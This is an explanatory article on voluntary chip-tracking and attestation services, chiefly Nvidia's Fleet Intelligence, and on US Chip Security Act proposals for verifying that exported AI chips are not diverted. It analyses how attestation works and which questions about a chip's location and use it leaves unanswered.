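# Voluntary chip-tracking and attestation services offered by chipmakers in place of legal mandates

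## What lawmakers want AI chips to do, and what chipmakers offer instead

Voluntary chip-tracking and attestation services let customers of AI chipmakers show where their chips are and that the chips are genuine. No law requires chipmakers to offer these services or customers to use them. Chipmakers have introduced them while the US Congress debates bills that would require some check of this kind for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, has done the most to develop these services.

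### Chips, firmware and signatures

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to perform a vast number of calculations at the same time. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this suits it to training and running large AI models. Nvidia's chips are called GPUs, for "graphics processing units", because the company first made them for computer games. They are installed in servers, and a large data centre holds many thousands of them.

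Firmware is the low-level program, written by the chipmaker and stored with the chip, that starts the hardware and controls how it behaves. A driver is a program in the server's operating system that passes work from applications to the chip. A telemetry agent is another program on the server that reads data about the chips, such as temperature and workload, and sends it to a monitoring service. Whoever administers the server can normally remove the agent or replace the driver. Firmware is harder to alter because modern GPUs load only firmware with the maker's digital signature.

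A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. In attestation, a chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity and firmware, and a verifier compares that statement with the values it expects. The verifier has to trust the key inside the chip and the maker's certificates that authenticate the key, together called the root of trust.

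### Export controls and diversion

Export controls require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced computing chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls, and their strictness has varied since. In January 2026, for example, ABC News reported that BIS had agreed to case-by-case review of applications for some mid-range chips, including Nvidia's H200.

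Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China within three months. In an October 2026 statement reported by Infobae, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

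An export licence sets a chip's destination at the time of sale, but BIS has few ways to learn where the chip is a year later, so both sides argue from partial evidence. The proposed new chip functions are meant to provide that missing information.

### From reporting a location to switching a chip off

A governance feature is a function of a chip or its software that lets someone other than the operator check or limit where the chip is used, who uses it, or how they use it. The proposals differ in how much power they would give that outsider.

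The mildest demand is that a chip report its location. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because its signals barely penetrate data centres and are easy to fake. The favoured method uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, which sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is not far away.

Attestation gives the outsider somewhat more, because it proves which chip is responding and which firmware it runs. In practice, a timed location check depends on attestation, because without proof of the chip's identity, another machine near the landmark server could reply in its place.

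A licence requirement goes much further. The chip or its firmware checks for a valid signed permission before the chip will work, and whoever issues these permissions can stop the chip by not renewing them. Remote disabling, commonly called a kill switch, goes furthest and lets an outside party shut the chip down by sending a command. Geofencing, a related measure, stops or slows the chip outside a permitted territory.

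Location reports and attestation provide information, and people decide how to act on it. A licence check or kill switch can stop the chip from working, so the operator has to trust whoever holds the keys. Nvidia publicly rejects all kill switches and backdoors.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced with others in May 2025. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill with "minimal changes", according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but had not released the final wording. The full scheme appears in the version Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in late June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

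That version covers chips and computers in the export-control classes for advanced AI hardware (3A090, 4A090 and some related numbers) if their makers design or market them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip that stays in the United States. The duties can apply to the company that designs a chip, but not to a factory that only fabricates it.

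Within one year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require every covered chip that is exported, or moved within or between foreign countries, to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. A report to Congress on suitable mechanisms is due within 210 days of enactment, and proposed regulations are due within 270.

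Press accounts usually give three ways to comply. Infobae, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of the premises, sworn statements by companies, and a signal with which the processor sends its position when it connects. The June text bears this out in outline and differs in the particulars:

- **Inspections.** Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination would count.
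- **Company statements.** A company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable may confirm periodically that all the chips are accounted for. The text does not ask for an oath, but it does ask for proof of continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The bill calls these statements "attestations", although they are assurances by people and have nothing to do with a chip's cryptographic signature.
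- **Signals.** The bill accepts "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server. Here the chip does not send its position at all. The server infers a distance from the delay.
- **Anything else that works.** The Secretary may accept other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The open-ended fourth item matters most for the vendors. The bill does not name any company's monitoring software, so such software would have to qualify either as a landmark-server check or under this general clause, and the Commerce Department would decide whether it did. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and parties.

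A chip could therefore satisfy the Act through audits alone, without any tracking technology. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, and described it as light regulation that gives companies credit for existing security practices. Politicians have promised more than this; Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Eastland quotes, wants every chip that leaves the country "tagged". Audits can also be evaded. The blogger Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, and that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating hardware in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for that reason.

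### How the wording changed

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025) was stricter, giving Commerce 180 days to have location verification in place. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August, for the previous defence bill, allowed a year.

| Version | What an exported chip must have | Deadline | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
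| May 2025, Office of Representative Huizenga | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Licence holders, when they have credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering |
| August 2025, U.S. House of Representatives | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | Licence holders |
| March 2026, quoted by Rehman | A mechanism to verify whether the chip was diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year | The final rule must include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
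| June 2026, Huizenga | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations | One year | The final rule may include such a duty |

The bill as introduced would have required exporters to report only when they obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company that never looked would have had little to report. In the 2026 versions, the reportable event is a failure to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that simply stops responding could therefore trigger a notice. However, the June text lets Commerce decide whether to impose this duty at all, and requires the department to ask the public which categories of persons it should cover.

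Much else in that text is discretionary. The Secretary may verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a register of where each one is and who uses it, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide information for the register. The Secretary may also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, the Secretary must find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export controls have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the Act. Breaking any rules still in force would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and carry that law's penalties.

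None of these versions requires a new chip design. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced, already allowed a mechanism to consist of software, firmware, hardware or physical security. It also set a deadline of 180 days and called for techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, according to an estimate in Transformer. Opponents took the short deadline as a sign that the bill was unrealistic, but it is at least as good a sign that the sponsors had existing chips in mind.

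Lawmakers nonetheless considered stronger features for a second stage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft that runs old and new wording together, includes a study of "workload verification" (checking what a chip computes) and of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 text omits both but keeps a weaker second stage. Commerce must assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment and may require them up to two years after completing the assessment, so improved mechanisms might arrive about four years after enactment.

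The July draft also added the clauses that supporters now rely on. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording is narrower. Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be construed "to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. This removes any duty to impose these things, but it does not clearly remove a power to impose them that the Secretary might find elsewhere. The sentence on hardware covers only location verification, so it would not apply to a later requirement for, say, tamper-resistant parts.

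### Foster's licence and the vendors' answer

Representative Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the Act's sponsors, has announced a stricter bill for 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, a diverted chip keeps working after the authorities locate it, and any penalty falls on people and companies. Foster's plan would have the chip itself enforce the rule. The June text does not require that kind of hindrance, so he needs a separate law. The announcement does not specify whether an unlicensed chip would not work at all or only fail to join a network, or who would issue the licences.

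Chipmakers have responded with services that they design and control themselves. Nvidia offers attestation for its newer GPUs and a monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, whose telemetry agent customers install on their own servers. Customers could choose whether to use these services until late 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Those companies must now use it as a condition of doing business with Nvidia, although the law still does not require it.

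These services might make a law less likely, later or weaker. The Chip Security Act was delayed and weakened between May 2025 and June 2026, but the drafts alone do not show whether the vendors' services contributed. The same services might also supply evidence for an international AI treaty, whose parties would need to know where large numbers of chips are and perhaps what they are doing. Rehman would make the Act's optional chip register compulsory partly for this purpose. A vendor's service might produce similar records sooner, but a rival government would have to trust records that depend on one American company's software and keys.

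## What makes an offering voluntary

Nvidia plans to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Whether it is still voluntary depends partly on who designs the feature, who decides whether it runs, who sees its output and the consequences of refusing. The answers distinguish an optional product from a condition of sale, a condition of an export licence and a duty set by statute.

| Arrangement | Who designs the feature | Who decides whether it runs | Who sees the output | What refusal costs |
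|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in product | The vendor | The customer | The customer, and the vendor if it hosts the service | The benefits of the product |
| Condition of sale | Usually the vendor | The vendor, for anyone who wants to buy | Whoever the terms of sale name | Future supplies, or whatever else the terms provide |
| Condition of an export licence | The government sets the requirement; vendor or customer supplies the means | The government, one transaction at a time | The licensing authority | The licence, and legal penalties for breaking its terms later |
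| Statutory duty | Lawmakers or regulators set the requirement; vendors usually supply the means | The government, for every chip the law covers | The authority that the law names | Legal penalties |

A feature's design alone does little to determine whether it is voluntary. If the Commerce Department accepted Nvidia's software as a "chip security mechanism" under the Chip Security Act, customers could be legally required to run the same code they had once installed by choice. How voluntary the feature is depends on who decides whether it runs and how hard it is for customers to refuse. A buyer who dislikes one vendor's terms can go to another, but switching may be costly for a neocloud that has many Nvidia GPUs and customers whose software runs on them.

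If only the customer sees the service's readings, the customer may be able to use them to find a failing fan, but a regulator learns nothing from them until the customer chooses to share them.

A service can be voluntary for the chipmaker but not for its customers. No law requires Nvidia to offer its service, but some of its customers could still have no choice about using it.

### From uptime tool to audit tool

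Nvidia demonstrated its fleet-management software privately before announcing it in December 2025 in a post titled *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. The post presented the software as a way to keep GPUs running. Operators could catch power spikes and hotspots, replace failing parts early and check that all their machines had the same settings. Customers would install the software agent themselves, and it could read data but not change how a GPU worked. The post did not mention export controls or smuggling. Nvidia also denied in the post that its GPUs contain "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

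Journalists saw Nvidia's software differently, because earlier press reports had described software that could track a GPU's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* treated the product as a possible deterrent to smuggling, but noted that being opt-in might limit its usefulness for this. Nvidia would also be unable to switch off a GPU that turned up in China.

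There was little public evidence for a location function at that stage. Tom's Hardware inferred it from the dashboard's "compute zones", which group machines at the same site. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, operators created these zones and assigned machines to them by hand, so a zone would have shown only the location an operator had entered. The notes that accompany the agent's code, which NVIDIA (2026) published in March, list what the agent monitors, including power, temperature, network usage and drivers, but not location.

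Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on 11 May 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026). Nvidia set out the terms in *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. The service is free to companies that own, operate or rent Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried it before general release and gave feedback. Its software agent is read-only and open source, so customers can inspect what it collects.

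To enrol a machine, an operator installs the agent, creates a token (a code that links the machine to the operator's account) and runs a command. The machine appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. The operator also chooses how long the service keeps the data; the default is 365 days.

The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service also checks each GPU by attestation, once a day or on demand. Attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so owners of the older Hopper GPUs get only the health data.

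Nvidia gathers anonymous fault data from all enrolled machines and plans to use it in models that predict failures. It therefore has a commercial reason to give the software away, apart from any law it might hope to avoid.

Later versions look more like tools for an auditor. According to Nvidia's release notes for *Fleet Intelligence*, the agent has assigned machines to compute zones automatically since version 1.4.1, and operators can no longer create or rename zones by hand. The notes do not explain how the agent determines the zone. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. An auditor could use the signature to detect a doctored report, and could also compare the serial numbers the service lists with shipping records. The signature would not reveal whether the agent had sent false data, and the agent runs on a server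 that the operator controls.

Nvidia also changed its description of the product. The announcement had been about uptime, but a year later, on 3 December, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia announced the requirement for non-US neoclouds the day before members of Congress were due to question Huang. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia's stated purpose, which is to let customers use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

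Nvidia still designs the software, but it now also decides whether the companies concerned must install it. Companies that refused used to lose a free dashboard, and Nvidia has not said what will happen to those that refuse now. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the requirement as a condition of buying. That is the most natural reading, because the software cannot stop a GPU that a customer already owns, and Nvidia's leverage comes mainly from future sales. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that Nvidia had disclosed neither enforcement procedures nor penalties.

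It is harder to tell whether the data is now seen by different people, because press accounts conflict. In the wording that Business Standard quotes, customers do the verifying. TechRadar reports that Nvidia verifies the hardware during BIS inspections, and NDTV Profit's *Export-Control Curbs* reports that Nvidia will gain visibility into how customers use and manage their GPUs. Customers who do their own verifying show BIS a report when it asks, whereas verification by Nvidia makes the company an inspector with its own copy of the evidence. The software would allow either arrangement, since the telemetry already goes to Nvidia's cloud service. Huang's written statement commits Nvidia to "sharing information" with the US government but does not specify whether this includes Fleet Intelligence data.

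The stated purpose also leaves out the governments of the countries where the chips are. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. A tool for BIS audits would not give him that information.

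Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has also not announced when neoclouds must comply, which generations of GPU the requirement covers, or whether BIS will receive data outside its audits. The choice of generations could matter a good deal, because a neocloud that enrolled only Hopper GPUs would have installed the tool without providing any signed proof of identity. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has not specified how it will check locations during audits. The number of companies affected is also uncertain. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says that "some" overseas AI cloud providers must use the tool, a limit that other reports do not mention.

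The change may be small for some of these companies. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) names Australia's IREN and the Dutch-based Nebius as firms that the requirement could affect, and IREN was already using the tool before its general release. Shares in both rose by about 9% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a heavy burden, although share prices move for many reasons.

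A customer with more to lose might install the tool even if Nvidia didn't require it. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to implement Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. He was speaking hypothetically, and there is no sign yet that BIS gives credit for enrolment. If it did, the software would still be formally optional, but an applicant that declined it would risk being denied a licence.

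### A condition of an export licence

The government can also attach its own conditions to export approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of Blackwell chips to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with a limit of 35,000 chips for each company. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance.

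There is some case for calling these terms voluntary, but compliance becomes compulsory once G42 or Humain takes delivery of the chips. Neither company had to buy American chips, and BIS was still "engaging" with both of them about the requirements when the department announced the approvals, so they may have had some say in the details. But a company that rejected the terms could not lawfully have received the chips, and one that broke them afterwards would face the US government, not just its supplier. Nvidia can waive its own conditions of sale, but it cannot release either company from a condition of its licence.

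Guards, inventories and written reports from staff would all fit the department's phrase, so a licence condition need not involve any function of the chip. Where it does, a service that the vendor already gives away may be the cheapest way to meet it. A customer could then be free to choose the tool but would still have to meet the condition.

The two approvals together cover up to 70,000 chips, nearly as many as Fleet Intelligence had reached in total a year later.

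### What the coverage figure means

Nvidia puts that total at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. As Voltgrid News points out, no outside party has checked the number, and Nvidia has not published how many of its GPUs are in use altogether, so nobody can calculate the tool's share from the company's figures.

It is still possible to estimate a rough upper limit on the share. In its May post, Nvidia said it runs "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" in its own DGX Cloud service, which means at least 200,000. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Warren's claim that Nvidia sold "nearly a million advanced chips" to China. If both figures are right and the chips are still in use, there are at least 1.1 million Nvidia GPUs in data centres, and 100,000 would be about 9% of them. Warren is a critic of the company and gave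 no breakdown of her number, so it deserves some caution. But the total leaves out all the GPUs that Nvidia has sold to the large American cloud companies and to most of the rest of the world, so the true share is probably much lower than 9%.

TecnoAndroid briefly notes that a larger count would not necessarily mean more protection against diversion. An honest operator has reason to enrol because it gets a free dashboard and a tidy record to show BIS, whereas a diverter that installed the agent would be collecting evidence against itself. Lowyat.NET describes a recent case in which Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia. A buyer that meant to send them on to China could have declined an optional agent.

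The more honest owners enrol, the more strongly a GPU's absence from the system suggests diversion. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 1,000 exported GPUs have been diverted and that no diverter enrols. If honest owners enrol 5% of the other 980, 951 GPUs remain unenrolled, including the 20 diverted ones. An inspector who finds that a GPU is not enrolled then learns almost nothing, because the chance that it has been diverted rises only from 2% to 2.1%. If honest owners enrol 95% of their GPUs, only 69 GPUs remain unenrolled, and the chance rises to 29%.

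Compulsion can therefore make an unenrolled GPU suspicious, which a popular opt-in product cannot do. Nvidia's requirement could have this effect among non-US neoclouds if nearly all of them complied. It would not reach a shell company that buys through a distributor and never presents itself as a neocloud. Somebody would also have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with sales records to identify the unenrolled GPUs.

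Enrolment could still help when a buyer diverts chips after installing the agent. The dashboard shows when each machine was "last seen", so if someone unplugs a server and ships it abroad, there would at least be a record of when it last reported. But a machine also stops reporting when it breaks down or an administrator removes the agent, and Nvidia has not explained how it will treat a neocloud whose machines stop reporting.

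### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel, which also make AI chips for data centres, both supply attestation with their server processors, AMD through a technology called SEV-SNP and Intel through one called TDX. Each prevents a server's owner from reading what is inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on that server. Before sending any data, the customer can use attestation to check the processor's firmware and the software that the virtual machine started with.

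This product is opt-in on all four questions. The chipmaker designs it, the cloud company chooses whether to offer it, and the customer chooses whether to check the statement and sees the result. Anyone who declines it loses only the protection it provides.

SEV-SNP and TDX let a customer check the operator's machine to protect itself from the operator. Lawmakers have a different purpose, export enforcement, which requires information about that machine to reach a government. Neither technology reports a location or compiles an inventory of chips, and both are features of ordinary central processors, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Any AMD or Intel accelerator that the Act covers would need another mechanism, such as a periodic audit.

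## How a chip proves its identity and firmware

Most of what Fleet Intelligence collects comes from software that the customer controls. Attestation gives stronger evidence because the server's software cannot read the key that the GPU uses to sign its report. Fleet Intelligence has the report checked by the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which Nvidia runs in the cloud, but the verifier can also be a program on the customer's machine or another company's service.

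### One attestation from start to finish

The check begins with a nonce, a fresh random number that the GPU must include in its signed reply. Without a nonce, an operator could save one good reply and resend it for years, even after changing the firmware or selling the GPU. An auditor who chooses the nonce knows that the GPU signed the reply afterwards, but if the operator's software chooses it, the operator could have obtained the reply earlier. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, the company's attestation tool accepts a nonce from the user, so an auditor could supply one.

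The GPU then reports measurements of its firmware and configuration. A measurement is usually a hash, a short string computed from a file or a group of settings. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so a verifier can detect the change without a copy of the file. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the procedure on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, and found 64 measurements in each report. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what they cover, including fixed hardware settings, the firmware, the GPU's state at startup and settings that can change while it runs.

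Measurements show which firmware version is running. They are needed even if the GPU loads only signed firmware, because an old release with a known security flaw may still have a valid signature.

Next the GPU signs the measurements together with the nonce. Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of some of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The burned-in key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The signature on the report prevents another machine from impersonating the GPU and reveals any change to the report on its way to the verifier. Deriving the attestation key from the firmware also makes it harder for altered firmware to report the hashes of the original, because the verifier checks that a firmware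 identifier in the certificate matches the report.

Anyone can generate a key and sign a report with it, so the verifier must check that the key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. On the H100, a chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. The driver supplies some of these certificates, including the root, but the verifier replaces the root with its own copy because a compromised driver could supply a false root and matching false certificates.

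The verifier also checks with Nvidia's certificate-status service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. This catches a genuine key that has leaked since Nvidia certified it. Revocation is especially important because a GPU's certificates may practically never expire. Intel's (2026) documentation for its own verification service shows a sample result with an expiry date of December 31, 9999. A GPU with a revoked certificate fails attestation but can still compute for an owner who doesn't ask for attestation.

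Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the expected values. Nvidia generates these values when it builds a version of its driver or of the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored with the GPU, and puts them in a signed file called a Reference Integrity Manifest. The verifier uses the version numbers in the GPU's report to fetch the matching manifests, then checks their signatures. The comparison detects a genuine GPU that is running altered or unknown firmware. Anyone can look up the manifests, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. Nvidia also publishes them for some of its network cards and switches.

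NRAS returns the result in a signed token, so nobody can change a fail to a pass in transit. The token contains an overall result and details for each GPU. In another of Intel's samples, one GPU passes and a second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions do not match the manifests. The overall result is therefore a fail, and Intel suggests that whoever relies on it could use the details to decide whether to take the second GPU offline.

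A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* notes that the verifier may find no manifest for the installed driver or VBIOS, perhaps because confidential computing does not support that version. A regulator that treated every fail as tampering would wrongly accuse some operators who had only installed an unsupported driver.

### Confidential computing

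Fleet Intelligence borrows this procedure from confidential computing, which protects data and code while they are being used, even from the machine's operator. For example, a hospital might analyse patient records on a rented GPU. Ordinary encryption protects the records on a disk or in transit, but the GPU has to process them in readable form, and without further protection the cloud company's administrators could read them then.

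Nvidia's GPUs rely on security features in the central processor for this protection. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX protects from the server's owner, and Nvidia's technology extends that protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the connections between the central processor and the GPU and among multiple GPUs. This protects the user's prompts, the text a model generates, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

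A customer needs to check a GPU before sending it data, because an encrypted connection is of little use if the device at the other end is a program imitating a GPU, or a real GPU whose firmware copies the data out. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the GPU releases the temporary keys for the connection only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues describe the last step somewhat differently for the H100. A verifier inside the customer's virtual machine reports the result, and the user can then choose to put the GPU into its ready state.

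In both descriptions, attestation protects a customer who has good reason to run the check honestly, because a false pass would expose their own data. In export enforcement, the operator of a diverted GPU would instead benefit from a false pass, or from no check at all, and the harm would fall on the government that restricted the export.

### The same check in Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence runs attestation only on machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. The agent obtains signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail to the Fleet Intelligence service. The result appears on the machine's status page, and customers can include it in their reports. A neocloud can therefore have its GPUs checked without moving its customers into confidential virtual machines. The check hides no data from the operator,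 who keeps full control of the server.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not Hopper GPUs, although Hopper hardware can produce signed attestation reports. Gu and colleagues obtained a signed report from an H100, and Intel's service accepts reports from H100s in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia's installation instructions give no reason for excluding Hopper. A neocloud with only Hopper GPUs could still give an auditor signed proof of their identity, but it would have to use confidential computing instead of Fleet Intelligence.

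Nvidia's *Configuration* page says the operator can change the daily attestation schedule, with intervals as short as five minutes, or switch attestation off. Both settings are in a file on the operator's server. The software does not force the operator to keep attestation running, so if a neocloud had to do so as a condition of supply, Nvidia would need to notice missing results and act on them.

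Each result applies only to the time of the check. If checks are daily, an operator could in principle run different firmware after one check and restore the approved version before the next. Unexpected checks on demand would make this riskier.

### What a pass proves

A pass indicates only that, at the time of the check, a GPU had a key that Nvidia had certified and not revoked, and its firmware and settings matched Nvidia's published values. The result also contains a unique device number, so it identifies the individual GPU as well as its model.

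NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that an attestation result can contain. The list covers the outcomes of the steps above, the GPU's model, its firmware versions and whether its debugging functions are switched off. It has no entry for the GPU's location, owner, user or purpose, or for the program the GPU is running.

| Question | Does a pass answer it? | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
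| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes | Sales records, to connect the device number with a buyer |
| Does its firmware match a version that Nvidia published? | Yes, at the time of the check | More frequent or unannounced checks |
| Where is it? | No | Timed replies or a site inspection |
| Who is using it, and for what purpose? | No | Contracts and checks on the cloud company's customers |
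| What program is it running? | No | Signed measurements of the software that uses the GPU |
| Are the agent's other readings true? | No | Independent checks of the server's software |

Suppose a company in Malaysia lawfully imports a Blackwell GPU and then secretly ships it to a data centre in Shanghai. The new owner leaves the firmware alone because the GPU already does everything they need. When a verifier sends a nonce, the GPU signs it with a valid key. Nvidia has not revoked the certificates, and the measurements match the manifests. The GPU passes, as it would have in Malaysia. Attestation has worked correctly, since the GPU is genuine and nobody has tampered with it.

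The device number could still help an inspector in Malaysia expose older cards with copied labels. But a server in Malaysia could forward the inspector's nonce to the GPU in Shanghai and return its signed reply. The signature proves which GPU replied but not where it is, so location checks also time the reply.

Nvidia may have a clue to a chip's location that the attestation result lacks. It states in the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to NRAS that it collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. An IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, often indicates the country, but it is weak evidence because an operator can send traffic through a relay in another country. The Fleet Intelligence agent has a setting for a relay, since many companies use them for ordinary network security. Nvidia lists its purposes as providing the service, security, debugging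 and troubleshooting. It does not mention export controls, and it undertakes to delete the data once it no longer needs them for those purposes.

To learn about the workload, a verifier needs measurements from outside the GPU, such as the central processor's signed measurement of a confidential virtual machine. A verifier that knows the hash of an approved program could use this measurement to confirm that the machine started with that program. The measurement does not by itself identify the data the program processes or any software it loads later. Fleet Intelligence's attestation covers only the GPU, so it does not show which program the machine started with.

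The measurements cover less of the server's software than their names suggest. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported installing a modified version of Nvidia's driver and finding that the GPU's measurements still passed. Someone replied that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the server's central processor. A customer who wants to verify the driver also needs attestation of the virtual machine.

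Passing attestation therefore does little to confirm the other data in Fleet Intelligence, which reach the service through the driver and the agent. A genuine GPU could pass every day while its operator sent false readings about how heavily it was used, so an inventory of attested GPUs is stronger evidence than a graph of their activity.

### Who has to be trusted

Nvidia controls nearly everything a pass depends on. It puts the keys into the GPUs, certifies them, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the expected measurements. When the verifier is NRAS, Nvidia also issues the result. Anyone who relies on a pass has to trust Nvidia to do all this honestly and keep its signing keys safe.

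In its documentation, Nvidia labels verification through its own cloud service *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label makes sense for a customer who worries mainly about a compromised server, because that server doesn't control NRAS or the manifests, but it doesn't reassure anyone who doubts Nvidia itself.

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, can check a confidential virtual machine and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in a single request. Intel usually verifies the central processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPUs' evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). If NRAS is unavailable, Intel cannot issue a result.

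Intel also offers a local verifier that compares the GPU's evidence with the expected values itself, without sending the evidence to NRAS for a verdict. The customer then no longer depends on Nvidia's service to make the comparison correctly or to be available at that moment. The local verifier still gets the reference manifests and the certificates' revocation status from Nvidia, so it could not detect a misleading reference value.

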